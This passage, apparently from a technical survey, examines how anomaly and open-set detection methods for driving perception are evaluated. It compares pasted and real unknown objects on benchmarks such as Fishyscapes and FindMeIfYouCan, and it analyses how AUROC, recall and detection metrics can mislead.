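The first row is the usual test, and its AUROC of 0.96 is far above the 0.76 that the system would achieve on real unknown objects. The second row recovers the 0.76 because both known and unknown objects have been pasted. The third row measures the effect of pasting alone and would be 0.5 if there were none. The second row's match is exact only if pasting lowers the scores of known and unknown objects equally, which is hard to verify. Even if it doesn't, a value well above 0.5 in the third row is a warning that pasting affects the scores.

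The control has to match the surrogates in every respect except class. If the unknown objects come from holiday photographs, the known ones should too, because otherwise the control doesn't test for a difference in camera. If a generative model produces the surrogates, the engineer can use it to generate a pedestrian in the same masked area. If they come from a second dataset, the control is pictures of known classes from that dataset. If they are made with mixup, the control is a blend of two pedestrians, which should usually still show a pedestrian.

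### Pasted and real objects in Fishyscapes

Fishyscapes, a public benchmark from ETH Zürich, tests the same anomaly segmentation methods on pasted and real objects. These methods score every pixel instead of every box. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (*The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, 2019) built it on Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes with 19 classes.

The benchmark's Static set has 1,000 test images with pasted objects from 12 classes absent from Cityscapes, including cows, sofas and aeroplanes. The Web set uses objects recently posted online, and Blum and colleagues planned to renew it every three months. The Lost & Found set has 275 real test photographs of objects on the road, taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes.

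The main metric is average precision, with unknown pixels as positives. Random scores would give 2.5% on Static and 0.3% on Lost & Found, where the objects are much smaller. The percentages are therefore not comparable across sets, and the ranking of the methods is more informative.

| Method | Lost & Found (real) | Static (pasted) | Web, March 2019 (pasted) | Web, June 2019 (pasted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
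| Dirichlet network | 34.3% | 31.3% | 27.7% | 43.6% |
| Extra class for unlabelled areas | 10.3% | 45.0% | 52.9% | 56.8% |
| Bayesian network | 9.8% | 48.7% | 52.1% | 54.7% |
| Learned density, several layers | 4.3% | 62.1% | 78.9% | 41.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 3.5% | 44.0% | 50.4% | 36.5% |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9% | 15.4% | 23.6% | 23.8% |

The density methods measure how unusual a pixel's features are compared with those in the training images. The Bayesian network makes several predictions, each with random parts of the network switched off, and measures how much the predictions differ. The Dirichlet network learns to spread its prediction evenly across classes for areas that Cityscapes leaves unlabelled.

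Learned density, which Blum and colleagues proposed, ranked first on Static, where the unknown objects are pasted in, but fifth of 11 variants on real objects. The Dirichlet network ranked seventh on Static and first on real objects. A developer who chose the best method on Static would have had an average precision of 4.3% on real objects, compared with 34.3% for the Dirichlet network.

Across all 11 variants, the rank correlation between Static and Lost & Found is 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The true value could be much lower or higher, because there are few variants and several are closely related. Average precision depends on prevalence, so the different shares of unknown pixels could also have changed the order. But the rankings also disagree on FPR95 with unknown pixels as positives, which does not depend on prevalence. For the ten variants that have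 this figure, the correlation is 0.52, and learned density ranks third on pasted objects and ninth on real ones.

Still, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of pasting. The real objects are smaller and of different types, and the photographs show housing areas, industrial areas and car parks that look unlike most Cityscapes streets. Blum and colleagues attribute the drop on real images to small objects and unfamiliar scenes. A cleaner experiment would be to photograph an object on a road, remove it, and then paste a picture of it in the same place.

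The two Web sets give better evidence that pasting matters. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues improved the blending by adding motion blur, blur that depends on the object's position in the image, and glow to imitate overexposure. The average precision of learned density fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The objects changed too, but harder objects should have made every method worse. All five density variants got worse, while all six other variants improved, though the softmax scores improved only slightly. The density methods had most likely been detecting the cruder blending.

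Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2021), in the journal version of *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, reach the same conclusion. From January 2020, they also pasted in known objects as a control, choosing at random for each image whether to paste an unknown object or a car, person, truck, bus, train or bike cut from the Cityscapes training images. This had no effect on the density methods, so they conclude that the better blending had apparently fixed the problem.

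However, the control cannot show whether methods respond to the random placement or the colour adjustment, because only the unknown objects went through those steps. The known objects also came from the same cameras as the background, and from images on which the networks had trained, while the unknown ones came from the internet. A method that only detects objects photographed with a different camera would therefore pass the control. For the Static set, a stricter control could easily have used cars, buses and people from Pascal VOC, the general photograph collection that supplied the unknown objects.

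### Real test sets disagree too

In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) reject synthetic test images as unrealistic and unrepresentative, and build two sets of real images. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 web images showing 26 types of unusual object, such as animals and strange vehicles, anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images showing 31 types of object on the road ahead, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

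Chan and colleagues also tested the methods on two versions of Lost & Found: the validation images from Fishyscapes and a filtered version of the original test set. All four sets consist of real photographs, but the methods rank very differently across them. The table gives the average precision of five of the ten methods they tested on all four.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Original Lost & Found, filtered |
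|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy | 85.5% | 85.1% | 44.3% | 77.9% |
| SynBoost | 56.4% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 81.8% |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 57.1% |
| Learned density | 37.5% | 0.8% | 8.9% | 61.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0% | 20.9% | 32.9% | 55.0% |

Learned density ranks third of the ten methods on the original Lost & Found and last on RoadObstacle21, although both datasets test for obstacles on real roads. Chan and colleagues explain that methods based on Cityscapes statistics do worse when the scenes look different, and RoadObstacle21 has many kinds of road surface. Unfamiliar roads seem to have done as much harm here as clumsy pasting did in Fishyscapes.

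For the ten methods, the rank correlations between pairs of these real sets range from 0.44 to 0.78 and average 0.61. The correlations between the pasted sets in Fishyscapes and its real one are 0.51 for Web in March, 0.65 for Static and 0.69 for Web in June. Pasted objects therefore predicted the ranking on one real set about as well as the real sets predicted one another. This comparison is rough because the two studies tested different methods and the real sets contain very different shares of unknown pixels, but it weakens the argument that real images are enough. A test set of real photographs can also be unrepresentative, especially if it is small. The Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, for example, contain only seven types of unknown object.

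Later methods do well on both pasted and real objects. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 95.3% on Static and 93.1% on Lost & Found, while the best results in 2019 were 62.1% and 34.3%. However, scores this high leave little room to distinguish between good methods, and results on a few types of object may not carry over to others.

### Letters, photographs and digits

The similarity between surrogates and known classes also matters. In Dhamija and colleagues' experiments on digit classification, the plain softmax network had a CCR, at an unknown acceptance rate of 1%, of 8% with Devanagari characters as the unknowns, 50% with printed letters, and 93% with small photographs of animals and vehicles. A developer who tested only with photographs would have greatly overestimated the network's performance on the other two.

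Networks trained with handwritten letters as unknowns also became better at rejecting photographs, but training with photographs gave no robustness against letters. Dhamija and colleagues explain that letters share many features with digits, while photographs look distinctly different. A network has to learn fine differences in stroke shape to reject letters, but it can reject photographs using much cruder features that don't help with letters.

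By this reasoning, road tests need surrogates that resemble known classes, such as a shopping cart or a mannequin, because a cow in the sky is too easy. But similarity alone doesn't guarantee that results will transfer. Dhamija and colleagues trained their larger network, which classifies photographs, with half of the groups in CIFAR-100 as unknowns. When the other half were the test unknowns, the Entropic Open-Set loss had a CCR of 35% at an unknown acceptance rate of 1%, compared with 23% for plain softmax. When house numbers were the test unknowns, it had 43%, compared with 46% for softmax. Training with unknowns improved results on new classes from the same collection but made them slightly worse on a different one.

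Koch and colleagues separate these effects by scoring each system on two tests. The "biased" test includes classes that served as unknowns in training, while the "unbiased" test uses only new ones. Training with unknowns improved open-set performance by up to 30% on the biased test, but generally by less on the unbiased one. They warn that the biased test overstates performance if a system will mostly encounter new classes. It can still be the right test for some uses, such as an airport camera that repeatedly sees the same people who are not on its list.

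### How easy unknowns hide hard ones

Many test sets mix several types of unknown object, and the AUROC over the mixture is an average of the AUROCs for the types. To prove this, let K be the score of a random known object and U the score of a random unknown one. Suppose a share wᵢ of the unknown objects belongs to type i, and Aᵢ is the AUROC when only that type is in the test. Drawing a random unknown object is the same as first drawing a type with probability wᵢ and then drawing an object of that type. By the law of total probability:

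AUROC = P(K > U) + ½P(K = U)

= Σ wᵢ × [P(K > U | type i) + ½P(K = U | type i)]

= Σ wᵢAᵢ

On a finite test set, AUROC is exactly a weighted average over the types of unknown object, because each type contributes its own share of the pairs. AUOSCR is also a weighted average, since the proof still works if only correctly classified known objects count.

Suppose 90% of the unknown objects in a test set are easy, with an AUROC of 0.99, and 10% are hard, with an AUROC of 0.60. The overall AUROC is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951, which looks good even though the system barely separates the hard objects from known ones. If half of the unknown objects on the road are hard, the AUROC there will be 0.795.

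The weights can also determine which system wins. Suppose a second system has an AUROC of 0.96 on easy unknowns and 0.80 on hard ones. Its overall AUROC in the same test is 0.944, so the first system still scores higher. The two systems tie when 87% of the unknown objects are easy, and the second wins when the share is lower. Test set designers choose these weights, often without meaning to, when they decide how many pictures of each type to include.

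Reporting the AUROC for each type separately avoids the problem and lets readers apply their own weights or look at the worst type. The unknown acceptance rate at a fixed threshold is a weighted average too. If the system in the example accepts 1% of easy unknowns and 60% of hard ones, the overall rate is 6.9%, and nearly nine in ten of the accepted unknowns are hard.

When unknown objects are the positives, AUPRC and FPR95 don't average in this way, because the mix of unknowns changes the precision used in AUPRC and the threshold used in FPR95. Calculating either metric for a different mix requires the original scores.

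### Known objects labelled as unknown

*In or Out?* examined the image collections that researchers use as surrogate unknowns for ImageNet classifiers and found that, in some of them, more than half of the images contain an object from one of the 1,000 known classes. Evaluations on these collections penalise a classifier for correctly recognising such an object. The paper therefore introduced NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a set of 5,879 individually checked images from 64 classes.

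The mixture formula gives the size of the distortion. Suppose a share c of the supposed unknowns are really known objects, and their scores are distributed like those of the other known objects. A random known object then outranks one of them half the time, so their AUROC is 0.5:

measured AUROC = (1 − c) × true AUROC + c / 2

If the mislabelled share of the unknowns, c, is 10% and the true AUROC is 0.98, the measured AUROC is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932. Even a perfect ranking would score only 0.95, or 0.75 if half of the unknowns were mislabelled. Mislabelling also multiplies the differences between systems by 1 − c, which makes it harder to tell which system is better.

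If the share of mislabelled objects is known, solving the formula for the true AUROC corrects the result. The correction is approximate because known objects that slip into a collection of unknowns may be unusual. Many could be small or half hidden in the background, and so score lower than typical known objects. Removing the mislabelled objects is safer. The formula also shows when a measured AUROC is suspiciously high. If 10% of the unknowns are mislabelled and a system's measured AUROC is still 0.98, the system must be ranking the mislabelled objects below other known ones. It may be responding to something that all images in the collection share, such as their resolution.

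The distortion is much worse at strict thresholds. If 10% of the supposed unknowns are really known objects, a threshold that accepts 95% of known objects will also accept about 95% of the mislabelled ones, so the measured unknown acceptance rate cannot be lower than about 9.5%. To bring it down to 1%, the threshold would have to reject at least 90% of the mislabelled objects, and so about 90% of all known objects. The CCR would then be at most about 10%, however good the system is.

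Road datasets have this problem as well. Chan and colleagues point out that the original Lost & Found labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes includes people and bicycles among its known classes. A system would lose marks for recognising a child as a person, which is the last thing a test for cars should encourage. When Chan and colleagues removed the affected images and others with invalid annotations, the number of labelled obstacles in the test set fell from 1,864 to 1,709. (Known classes also turn up among the unknowns in object-detection benchmarks.)

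A clear rule about what counts as unknown prevents some of these errors, but no rule covers every object. Chan and colleagues note that the boundaries between cars, vans and rickshaws are fuzzy. They excluded ambiguous areas from scoring in RoadAnomaly21. For RoadObstacle21, they avoided the problem by having systems detect anything on the road that a car shouldn't drive over, whether or not its class is known. That task is arguably closer to what a driver needs, but it doesn't measure whether a system can tell known objects from unknown ones.

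### The case for synthetic tests

Blum and colleagues argue in the journal version that a fixed set of real images cannot test for the unexpected, because over time it favours the methods that suit its objects. They wanted a set that changes several times a year, but photographing and labelling new street scenes that often would be too expensive. Pasting objects into existing images lets them reuse street scenes that already have labels. Researchers submit a working program instead of a list of results, so the benchmark can test it on objects collected after they wrote it.

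They chose pasting over rendering because pictures of varied objects are much easier to find than detailed 3D models. Rendering, however, guarantees physically plausible positions and consistent lighting. They acknowledge that researchers still disagree about which looks more realistic.

Synthetic tests also give developers control. An engineer can put the same wardrobe at 20, 40 and 80 metres, in sun and in rain, and see when the detector starts to classify it as a van. In real photographs, distance, weather and object type change together. Synthetic tests are also safer because nobody has to leave a wardrobe on a motorway or wait for an animal to stray onto one. Developers can stage real tests on closed roads, but those cover fewer places and include less traffic.

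The number of images in a synthetic set can overstate its coverage. Pasting one dog into 1,000 streets tests only one unknown object, as does filming one cart for 1,000 frames. A synthetic set is broad only if it has many different objects.

The Fishyscapes results give some reason for caution about using synthetic tests, even if only to rule systems out. That use assumes that a system that misses a crudely pasted object would also miss a real one. Softmax entropy fit this assumption, doing badly on both pasted and real objects. But the Dirichlet network had a mediocre rank on the pasted objects in Static and the highest average precision on real objects, so dropping it after the pasted test would have been a mistake by that measure.

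Developers can instead check their synthetic test against a small number of matched real cases. They could photograph 50 objects on a closed road, then paste pictures of the same objects into the same places. Suppose the system rejects 15 objects only when they are pasted and two only when they are real. The pasted test would then overstate the rejection rate by 13 objects in 50, or 26 percentage points. If pasting made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 400 such tests. Fifty objects are far too few to show that a system rarely accepts unknowns, but they are enough to reveal an error this large in the synthetic test.

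## What do both metrics leave out in object detection?

AUROC and OSCR leave out every unknown object for which the detector outputs no box, whether the test uses photographs or pasted surrogates. In one test described below, a system with an AUROC of 97.7% flagged only 3.4% of the labelled unknown objects, mainly because the detector drew no usable box around the others.

### How an unknown object loses its box

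A typical detector starts with many candidate boxes, usually about a thousand per image according to Montoya and colleagues, and calculates a confidence value for each known class in each box. It then discards every box whose highest value is below a confidence cut. Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same object, so many detectors keep the most confident one and delete those that overlap it heavily. After these steps, a rejection method scores only the boxes that are left and compares their scores with the rejection threshold.

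The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

An unknown object can disappear at each stage. The detector may propose no box for a ladder, because training rewards it for treating everything unlabelled as background. It may propose a box but give it a confidence of 0.15 for "motorcycle". A threshold of 0.30 then discards the box, even though the low confidence would have helped a rejection method flag the ladder as unknown. Removing duplicates can also delete the box around a parcel on a cyclist's back if it overlaps the cyclist's box too much.

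Engineers usually tune the confidence cut on known objects only. Montoya and colleagues choose the cut that maximizes mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure of detection quality averaged over the known classes. They point out that a lower cut would give the rejection method more candidates and could help it find more unknown objects. It would probably also let through more boxes around bare road.

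### One hundred unknown objects

Suppose a test contains 100 unknown objects. The detector draws no box around 60 of them. Of the other 40, the system rejects 30 as unknown and accepts 10 as known classes. It therefore rejects 75% of the unknown objects that have boxes, but 30% of all the unknown objects in the test.

The AUROC on the 40 boxed objects can easily be 0.95. In the two-normal model with equal spreads, a system with that AUROC rejects 75% of unknown objects at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is 30 of the 40 here. The table compares this system, A, with a system B that has a lower AUROC but boxes twice as many unknown objects. Both have a false-alarm rate of 5%.

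| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on boxed objects | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Unknown objects with a box | 40 | 80 |
| Flagged as unknown | 30 | 45 |
| Taken for a known class | 10 | 35 |
| Ignored | 60 | 20 |

System B flags 50% more objects than system A and ignores a third as many, but it mistakes more than three times as many for known classes. Which system is safer depends on how bad it is to ignore an object compared with mislabelling it. AUROC alone would favour A without taking that comparison into account.

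Giving the ignored objects an artificial score doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking of the two systems then depends on the score chosen. If the ignored objects get the lowest possible score, as though the system had rejected them, A's AUROC over all 100 objects is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98, and B's is 0.92. If they get the highest possible score, as though the system had accepted them, A's AUROC is 0.38 and B's is 0.72. A report therefore needs to state the share of ignored objects separately.

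### The VOS benchmark

Most research on rejecting a detector's boxes has used a benchmark that cannot measure how many objects the detector ignores. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this benchmark, along with a method that trains the detector to give low scores to synthetic outliers in feature space.

The benchmark uses two sets of known classes, the 20 in Pascal VOC and those in BDD100k, a collection of street scenes. The unknown images are subsets of COCO and OpenImages, two larger collections of general photographs. Du and colleagues write that they checked by hand that these images contained no known classes.

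If that is true, the test needs no labels for the unknown objects. Every box the detector outputs on an unknown image must be a mistake, so it counts as an unknown object, whatever it surrounds. Every box on the known test images counts as a known object. AUROC then measures how well the scores separate the two groups of boxes.

This design is convenient, but it measures how well a system catches a detector's mistakes, not how well it finds unknown objects. Montoya and colleagues show an image in which the detector overlooks the camels and labels something else a car. If the system rejects the "car", it gets full credit for that image, because the missed camels don't affect the result.

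For the detector trained on street scenes and tested on OpenImages, Du and colleagues report an AUROC of 88.5% with their method, VOS, and 77.4% with the largest softmax value. When Montoya and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' published detectors, the one trained with VOS output no box on 54% of these unknown images, and the ordinary one output none on 59%. The AUROC figures therefore describe less than half of the images.

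The other detector, trained on Pascal VOC, produced no boxes in 24% to 36% of its unknown images. These figures understate the problem, because an image with one box around a tree may still contain five objects that the detector missed.

### FindMeIfYouCan

Montoya and colleagues also found that the unknown images contained known classes. People or parts of people appeared in 106 images and dining tables in 142. The tables were often missed because the original labels covered the cutlery and food but not the table under them. These mislabelled objects distort AUROC in the same way they do in image classification.

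Their benchmark, FindMeIfYouCan, removes these images, adds new ones and uses the labelled boxes of the unknown objects. It has 7,767 images in three groups. For the detector trained on Pascal VOC, the "near" images show unknown objects that resemble a known class, such as zebras (similar to horses), foxes (dogs) and laptops (televisions). The "far" images show unknown objects that are less similar to the known classes. The "farther" images are for the detector trained on street scenes, which look least like general photographs. Montoya and colleagues confirmed this ordering with CLIP, a network that represents images so that similar ones lie close together.

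An unknown object counts as found if the system flags a box as unknown and that box has an IoU above 0.5 with the object's labelled box. By this standard, the systems found about 14% of the near objects on average. In the farther group, methods that use the detector's outputs found about 3%, and methods that use only its internal features found about 9%.

The table shows results for one widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, with two scoring methods. GEN measures how evenly the softmax values are spread over the classes, and LaRD measures how much the network's internal features differ from those of training objects. Every unknown object is flagged, taken for a known class or ignored, so the last column follows from the two before it.

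| Unknown images | Method | AUROC | Flagged as unknown | Taken for a known class | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | GEN | 87.4% | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.6% |
| COCO, far | GEN | 84.5% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80.3% |
| OpenImages, near | GEN | 82.8% | 16.9% | 15.9% | 67.2% |
| OpenImages, far | GEN | 83.7% | 6.9% | 5.4% | 87.7% |
| COCO, farther | LaRD | 96.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 95.1% |
| OpenImages, farther | LaRD | 97.7% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 96.0% |

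From near to far, AUROC changes by at most three percentage points, but the share of flagged objects falls by more than half. The two rows with the highest AUROCs have the lowest shares of flagged objects. In the last row, only about one in six boxes flagged as unknown matches a labelled unknown object, so the 97.7% AUROC mostly reflects boxes around something else.

In image classification, unknown objects that resemble known ones are the hardest to reject. In detection, Montoya and colleagues found that such objects were easier to find, but the systems also mistook more of them for known classes. This is probably because a detector trained on horses will draw a box around a zebra, while a detector trained on street scenes may never draw one around a camel.

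Changing the scoring method cannot fix this. On the farther OpenImages set, Montoya and colleagues tried 12 scoring methods on the ordinary Faster R-CNN. With each method, the detector either flagged or mistook for a known class only 4.0% to 4.2% of the unknown objects. It missed the other 96%, so even a perfect scoring method could not have flagged more than about 4%.

The 9% average for feature-based methods is probably too optimistic because it includes results from RT-DETR, a newer detector on which the best of these methods flagged between 15% and 25% of the farther objects. Montoya and colleagues started from a version of RT-DETR that its developers had already trained on COCO, so it had learned from labelled examples of many of the "unknown" classes. On the other detectors, no method flagged more than 6.3% of the farther objects.

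The figures may also be too low for a car, because the farther images are general photographs rather than road scenes, and a loose box around an object counts as ignoring it. Across all methods, detectors and image sets, AUROC correlated moderately with most of the new metrics (the correlations for AUROC and FPR95 ranged from 0.56 to 0.70 in absolute value). A higher AUROC therefore tends to go with better results on unknown objects, but it doesn't indicate how many of them the system will find.

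### Metrics that count missed objects

Researchers in open-set object detection, who try to find the unknown objects themselves, use a different set of metrics. Four counts are enough to define most of them:

- F is the number of unknown objects that the system flags as unknown.
- M is the number that it takes for a known class.
- D is the number that it ignores.
- S is the number of boxes flagged as unknown that match no unknown object.

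Unknown recall = F / (F + M + D)

Unknown precision = F / (F + S)

Absolute open-set error (AOSE) = M

Normalised open-set error (nOSE) = M / (F + M + D)

Montoya and colleagues proposed nOSE because AOSE grows with the number of unknown objects in the test set, which makes it useless for comparing datasets. Unknown recall, nOSE and the ignored share, D / (F + M + D), always add up to 100%.

Unknown average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for unknown objects. The curve stops at the highest recall the system reaches, so a system that boxes only 40% of the unknown objects cannot score above 0.40, even if it ranks its detections perfectly.

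Wilderness impact measures how much unknown objects reduce the precision of the known classes:

wilderness impact = (precision without unknown objects / precision with them) − 1

Suppose the system outputs N known-class boxes when no unknown objects are present, and T of them are correct, so its precision is T / N. Adding unknown objects creates M more wrong boxes, which lowers the precision to T / (N + M). Dividing the original precision by the lowered one and subtracting one gives M / N, the number of unknown objects mistaken for known classes per original known-class box.

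System A, from the earlier example, mistook 10 of 100 unknown objects for known classes, so its AOSE is 10 and its nOSE is 10%. Suppose the test also contains 400 boxed known objects. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the system accepts 380 of them and rejects 20, so its wilderness impact is 10 / 380, or 2.6%. If it also flags ten patches of bare road as unknown, its unknown precision is 30 / (30 + 20 + 10), or 50%.

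AOSE, nOSE and wilderness impact are seriously flawed because a detector that ignores every unknown object gets a perfect zero on all three. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, explain that AOSE and wilderness impact were meant for an older task, in which the detector only had to avoid mistaking unknown objects for known ones. Many later papers kept the metrics even though their detectors were also supposed to find unknown objects.

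Hosoya and colleagues also object that AOSE and wilderness impact are measured at a single operating point. Earlier studies counted AOSE over all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.05, and measured wilderness impact where the detector finds 80% of the known objects. When Hosoya and colleagues varied the confidence threshold, the ranking of the methods changed. They recommend average precision, which covers the whole range of thresholds, for both known and unknown objects.

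### Is a car's tyre an object?

Average precision requires someone to label every unknown object in the test, because correct detections of unlabelled objects count as errors. If the ten patches of "bare road" in the example were really unlabelled traffic cones, the system's true unknown precision would be 40/60, or 67%, instead of 50%. *OSR-ViT* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2024) rejects average precision for unknown objects for this reason, and describes the accepted standard as unknown recall with a fixed number of boxes per image, usually 100.

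*Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) also uses recall, and adds a test on GraspNet-1billion, a completely labelled dataset made for robotic grasping. Complete labels are possible there because someone chose the objects in each scene, which is not the case on a street.

Hosoya and colleagues argue that complete labels are impossible in principle if "unknown" means anything outside the known classes, because nobody has defined what an object is. For example, it is unclear whether a car's wheels, tyres, side mirrors and headlights each count as unknown objects that the detector should find. This problem doesn't arise in image classification, but a detector has to determine which things to put boxes around.

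One proposal is to limit the unknown objects to new members of a broader group that contains the known classes. For example, if the known classes are traffic signs from one region, the unknown objects are traffic signs from elsewhere, and everything else is background. Annotators can then label every unknown object, which makes average precision meaningful.

The published methods did badly on this narrower task. The table gives the unknown average precision of three of them and of two simple baselines, which flag a box as unknown if its highest class score is close to its second highest.

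| Method | Animals | Vehicles | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 15.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| VOS | 6.1% | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| OpenDet | 33.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Baseline on Faster R-CNN | 34.2% | 15.9% | 3.0% |
| Baseline on FCOS | 41.8% | 18.7% | 4.4% |

OpenDet was the best published method on the usual benchmark at the time, but both baselines beat it on animals and vehicles without special training. It came first on traffic signs, but its average precision was only 9.9% on unknown signs, compared with 51.8% on known ones. Good results on AOSE and wilderness impact had hidden how poorly these methods found unknown objects.

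The restriction suits unfamiliar signs and vehicles, but it doesn't cover a ladder or a fallen mattress, which belong to none of the groups a road detector is trained on. RoadObstacle21's rule may work better for these because it covers anything on the road that a car shouldn't drive over. Under that rule, a tyre lying in the lane counts as a separate object, but a tyre on a parked car doesn't. Annotators would still disagree about some cases, such as a flattened cardboard box, but far less often than about what counts as an object in general.

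### Progress by 2026

More complete labels can change results considerably. Zhang and colleagues removed a few ambiguous images from an existing dataset, COCO-Mixed, and relabelled the rest. The new version, COCO-Open, has 890 images and 1,853 labelled unknown objects, up from 433 in COCO-Mixed.

They used it to test their own method, NAN-SPOT, which is meant to detect whether a box contains any object at all. It takes an ordinary detector and averages the strength of the active units in the last hidden layer. A small separate model combines this average with the detector's confidence and the size and position of the box. If the model's output is high but the confidence in every known class is low, the system labels the box as unknown.

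| Method | Unknown recall, COCO-Mixed | Unknown recall, COCO-Open | AOSE, COCO-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR (2022) | 17.8% | 13.5% | 3,755 |
| CAT (2023) | 15.9% | 9.6% | 4,131 |
| PROB (2023) | 46.9% | 37.6% | 1,855 |
| HYP-OW (2024) | 48.7% | 37.5% | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT (2026) | 48.1% | 39.2% | 308 |

Recall fell for every method when the labels became more complete. Researchers often prefer recall to precision because detecting unlabelled objects doesn't lower it, but these results show that missing labels can still inflate recall. Annotators probably label the most obvious objects first, and detectors find those more easily. If all 433 original objects stayed in the new version, NAN-SPOT found 48% of them and only about 36% of the added ones.

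Recall has improved slowly since 2023. NAN-SPOT leads PROB by 1.6 percentage points, but with 1,853 objects, each figure has a standard error of about one point. Without its new measure of unit strength, NAN-SPOT's recall would have been 37.4%, about the same as PROB's. NAN-SPOT was also trained on several hundred images with labelled unknown objects.

Its other gains are clearer. It mistakes far fewer unknown objects for known classes, and the added model trains in about a minute on top of an existing detector, whereas the other methods needed at least 140 hours of processor time. However, AOSE must be counting boxes rather than objects here, because two of the methods have more errors than there are labelled unknown objects, and PROB has two more. Dividing 308 by 1,853 would therefore not give a valid nOSE.

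A recall of 39.2% means the system still missed about six in ten unknown objects, even though the test generously allowed 100 boxes per image, when an average image has fewer than eight labelled objects. Recall doesn't penalise the surplus boxes, but a car that treated them all as obstacles could hardly move. The test was also strict in averaging recall over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so the 39.2% isn't comparable with the 14% in FindMeIfYouCan, which required only an IoU above 0.5.

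### An OSCR curve for boxes

OSCR could count objects that the detector misses if its two axes used all labelled objects instead of only those with a predicted box. The vertical axis would be the share of all known objects that have a predicted box, the right class and a score at or above the threshold. A known object that the detector misses would lower this share.

The horizontal axis is harder to adapt. If it stayed the share of unknown objects accepted as known, a detector could score well by failing to detect any of them. It should instead be the share of unknown objects that the system fails to flag as unknown, either by accepting them as known or by not detecting them. For a detector that fails to detect 60% of unknown objects, the curve would start at 60%, since no threshold can lower the share below that.

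The area under this curve is the share of pairs in which both objects have a box, the known object has the right class and the known object scores higher. It therefore splits into three factors:

area = share of known objects boxed × share of unknown objects boxed × AUOSCR on boxed objects

In the twelve-object example, every object had a box and AUOSCR was 18/32, or 0.563. If the detector produces no box for the shopping cart, the ordinary AUOSCR rises to 16/24, or 0.667, because the most difficult unknown object is no longer included in the calculation. The new area falls to 16/32, or 0.50.

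Inkawhich and colleagues proposed a similar metric, average open-set precision. They set the threshold to reach each of 21 levels of unknown recall, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and average the mAP of the known classes across these levels. The mAP counts as zero at any level the system cannot reach. A detector that boxes 40% of the unknown objects can reach at most nine of the 21 levels, so its score cannot exceed 43% of its highest mAP.

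Both metrics need a rule for matching boxes to objects, and the rule can change the result. A common rule requires an IoU of at least 0.5, which is stricter than it sounds. If a box is the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width, the shared area is two thirds of the box and the total area is four thirds, so the IoU is exactly 0.5. If a distant wooden board appears six pixels tall, a box of the right size that sits three pixels too high has an IoU of only 0.33, so the board counts as ignored. A looser rule might suit distant objects better, if researchers set it before the test.

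The rule must also specify how to handle several boxes around one object. Hosoya and colleagues noticed that detectors often draw two boxes around the same object, one labelled with a known class and one labelled "unknown". Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Proposals* that this happens because detectors judge overlapping boxes independently, and that the usual step of removing duplicates doesn't resolve the conflict. Their method groups the overlapping boxes and makes one decision for the whole group. They report an average gain of 6.83% over the next-best method on a combined measure of known and unknown detection.

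A detector may output conflicting labels for the same object. If an unknown trolley has one box labelled "cyclist" and another labelled "unknown", counting it as flagged would hide the wrong label that the planner also receives. A cautious rule would use the matching box with the highest score, so the trolley counts as accepted if the system accepts any of its boxes. The same rule works for known objects, where the class of that box has to be right.

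Boxes that match no labelled object belong on neither axis. Inkawhich and colleagues put them in a background group and calculate a separate AUROC for how well the system distinguishes objects from background. For a road test, the number of such boxes per kilometre would be easier to interpret, because each could make the car brake unnecessarily. Reporting this number next to the curve would also show when a detector finds more unknown objects by drawing boxes everywhere.

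## Will a threshold chosen in advance hold up after deployment?

Engineers have to set a single threshold for a car's perception system before they know which unknown objects the car will meet. AUROC and AUOSCR average over all thresholds, so they don't help with choosing one. Researchers often use the test data to set the threshold for figures at a fixed error rate, so these figures are less close to practice than they look. To report the CCR at an unknown acceptance rate of 1%, for example, they put the threshold where 1% of the unknown test objects score at or above it. Engineers can't do this with objects that the car hasn't met yet.

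A threshold for a fixed false-alarm rate is easier to choose in advance because it depends only on known objects, which engineers can collect. The unknown acceptance rate at that threshold depends on which unknown objects the detector encounters after deployment.

### One threshold for several kinds of unknowns

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that benchmarks treat every collection of unknown images as a separate task, often with its own threshold. In 2023, they tested ODIN and SNGP with the same threshold for every collection, which they chose in two ways. In one, they used only known images and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the other, they used surrogate unknowns (small photographs from 100 other classes) and set the threshold where the false-alarm rate equalled the share of surrogates accepted.

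| Method and unknown images | AUROC | Unknowns accepted, threshold from known images | Unknowns accepted, threshold from surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, unfamiliar photographs | 99.1% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| ODIN, scenes | 97.9% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| ODIN, house numbers | 89.9% | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, unfamiliar photographs | 97.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
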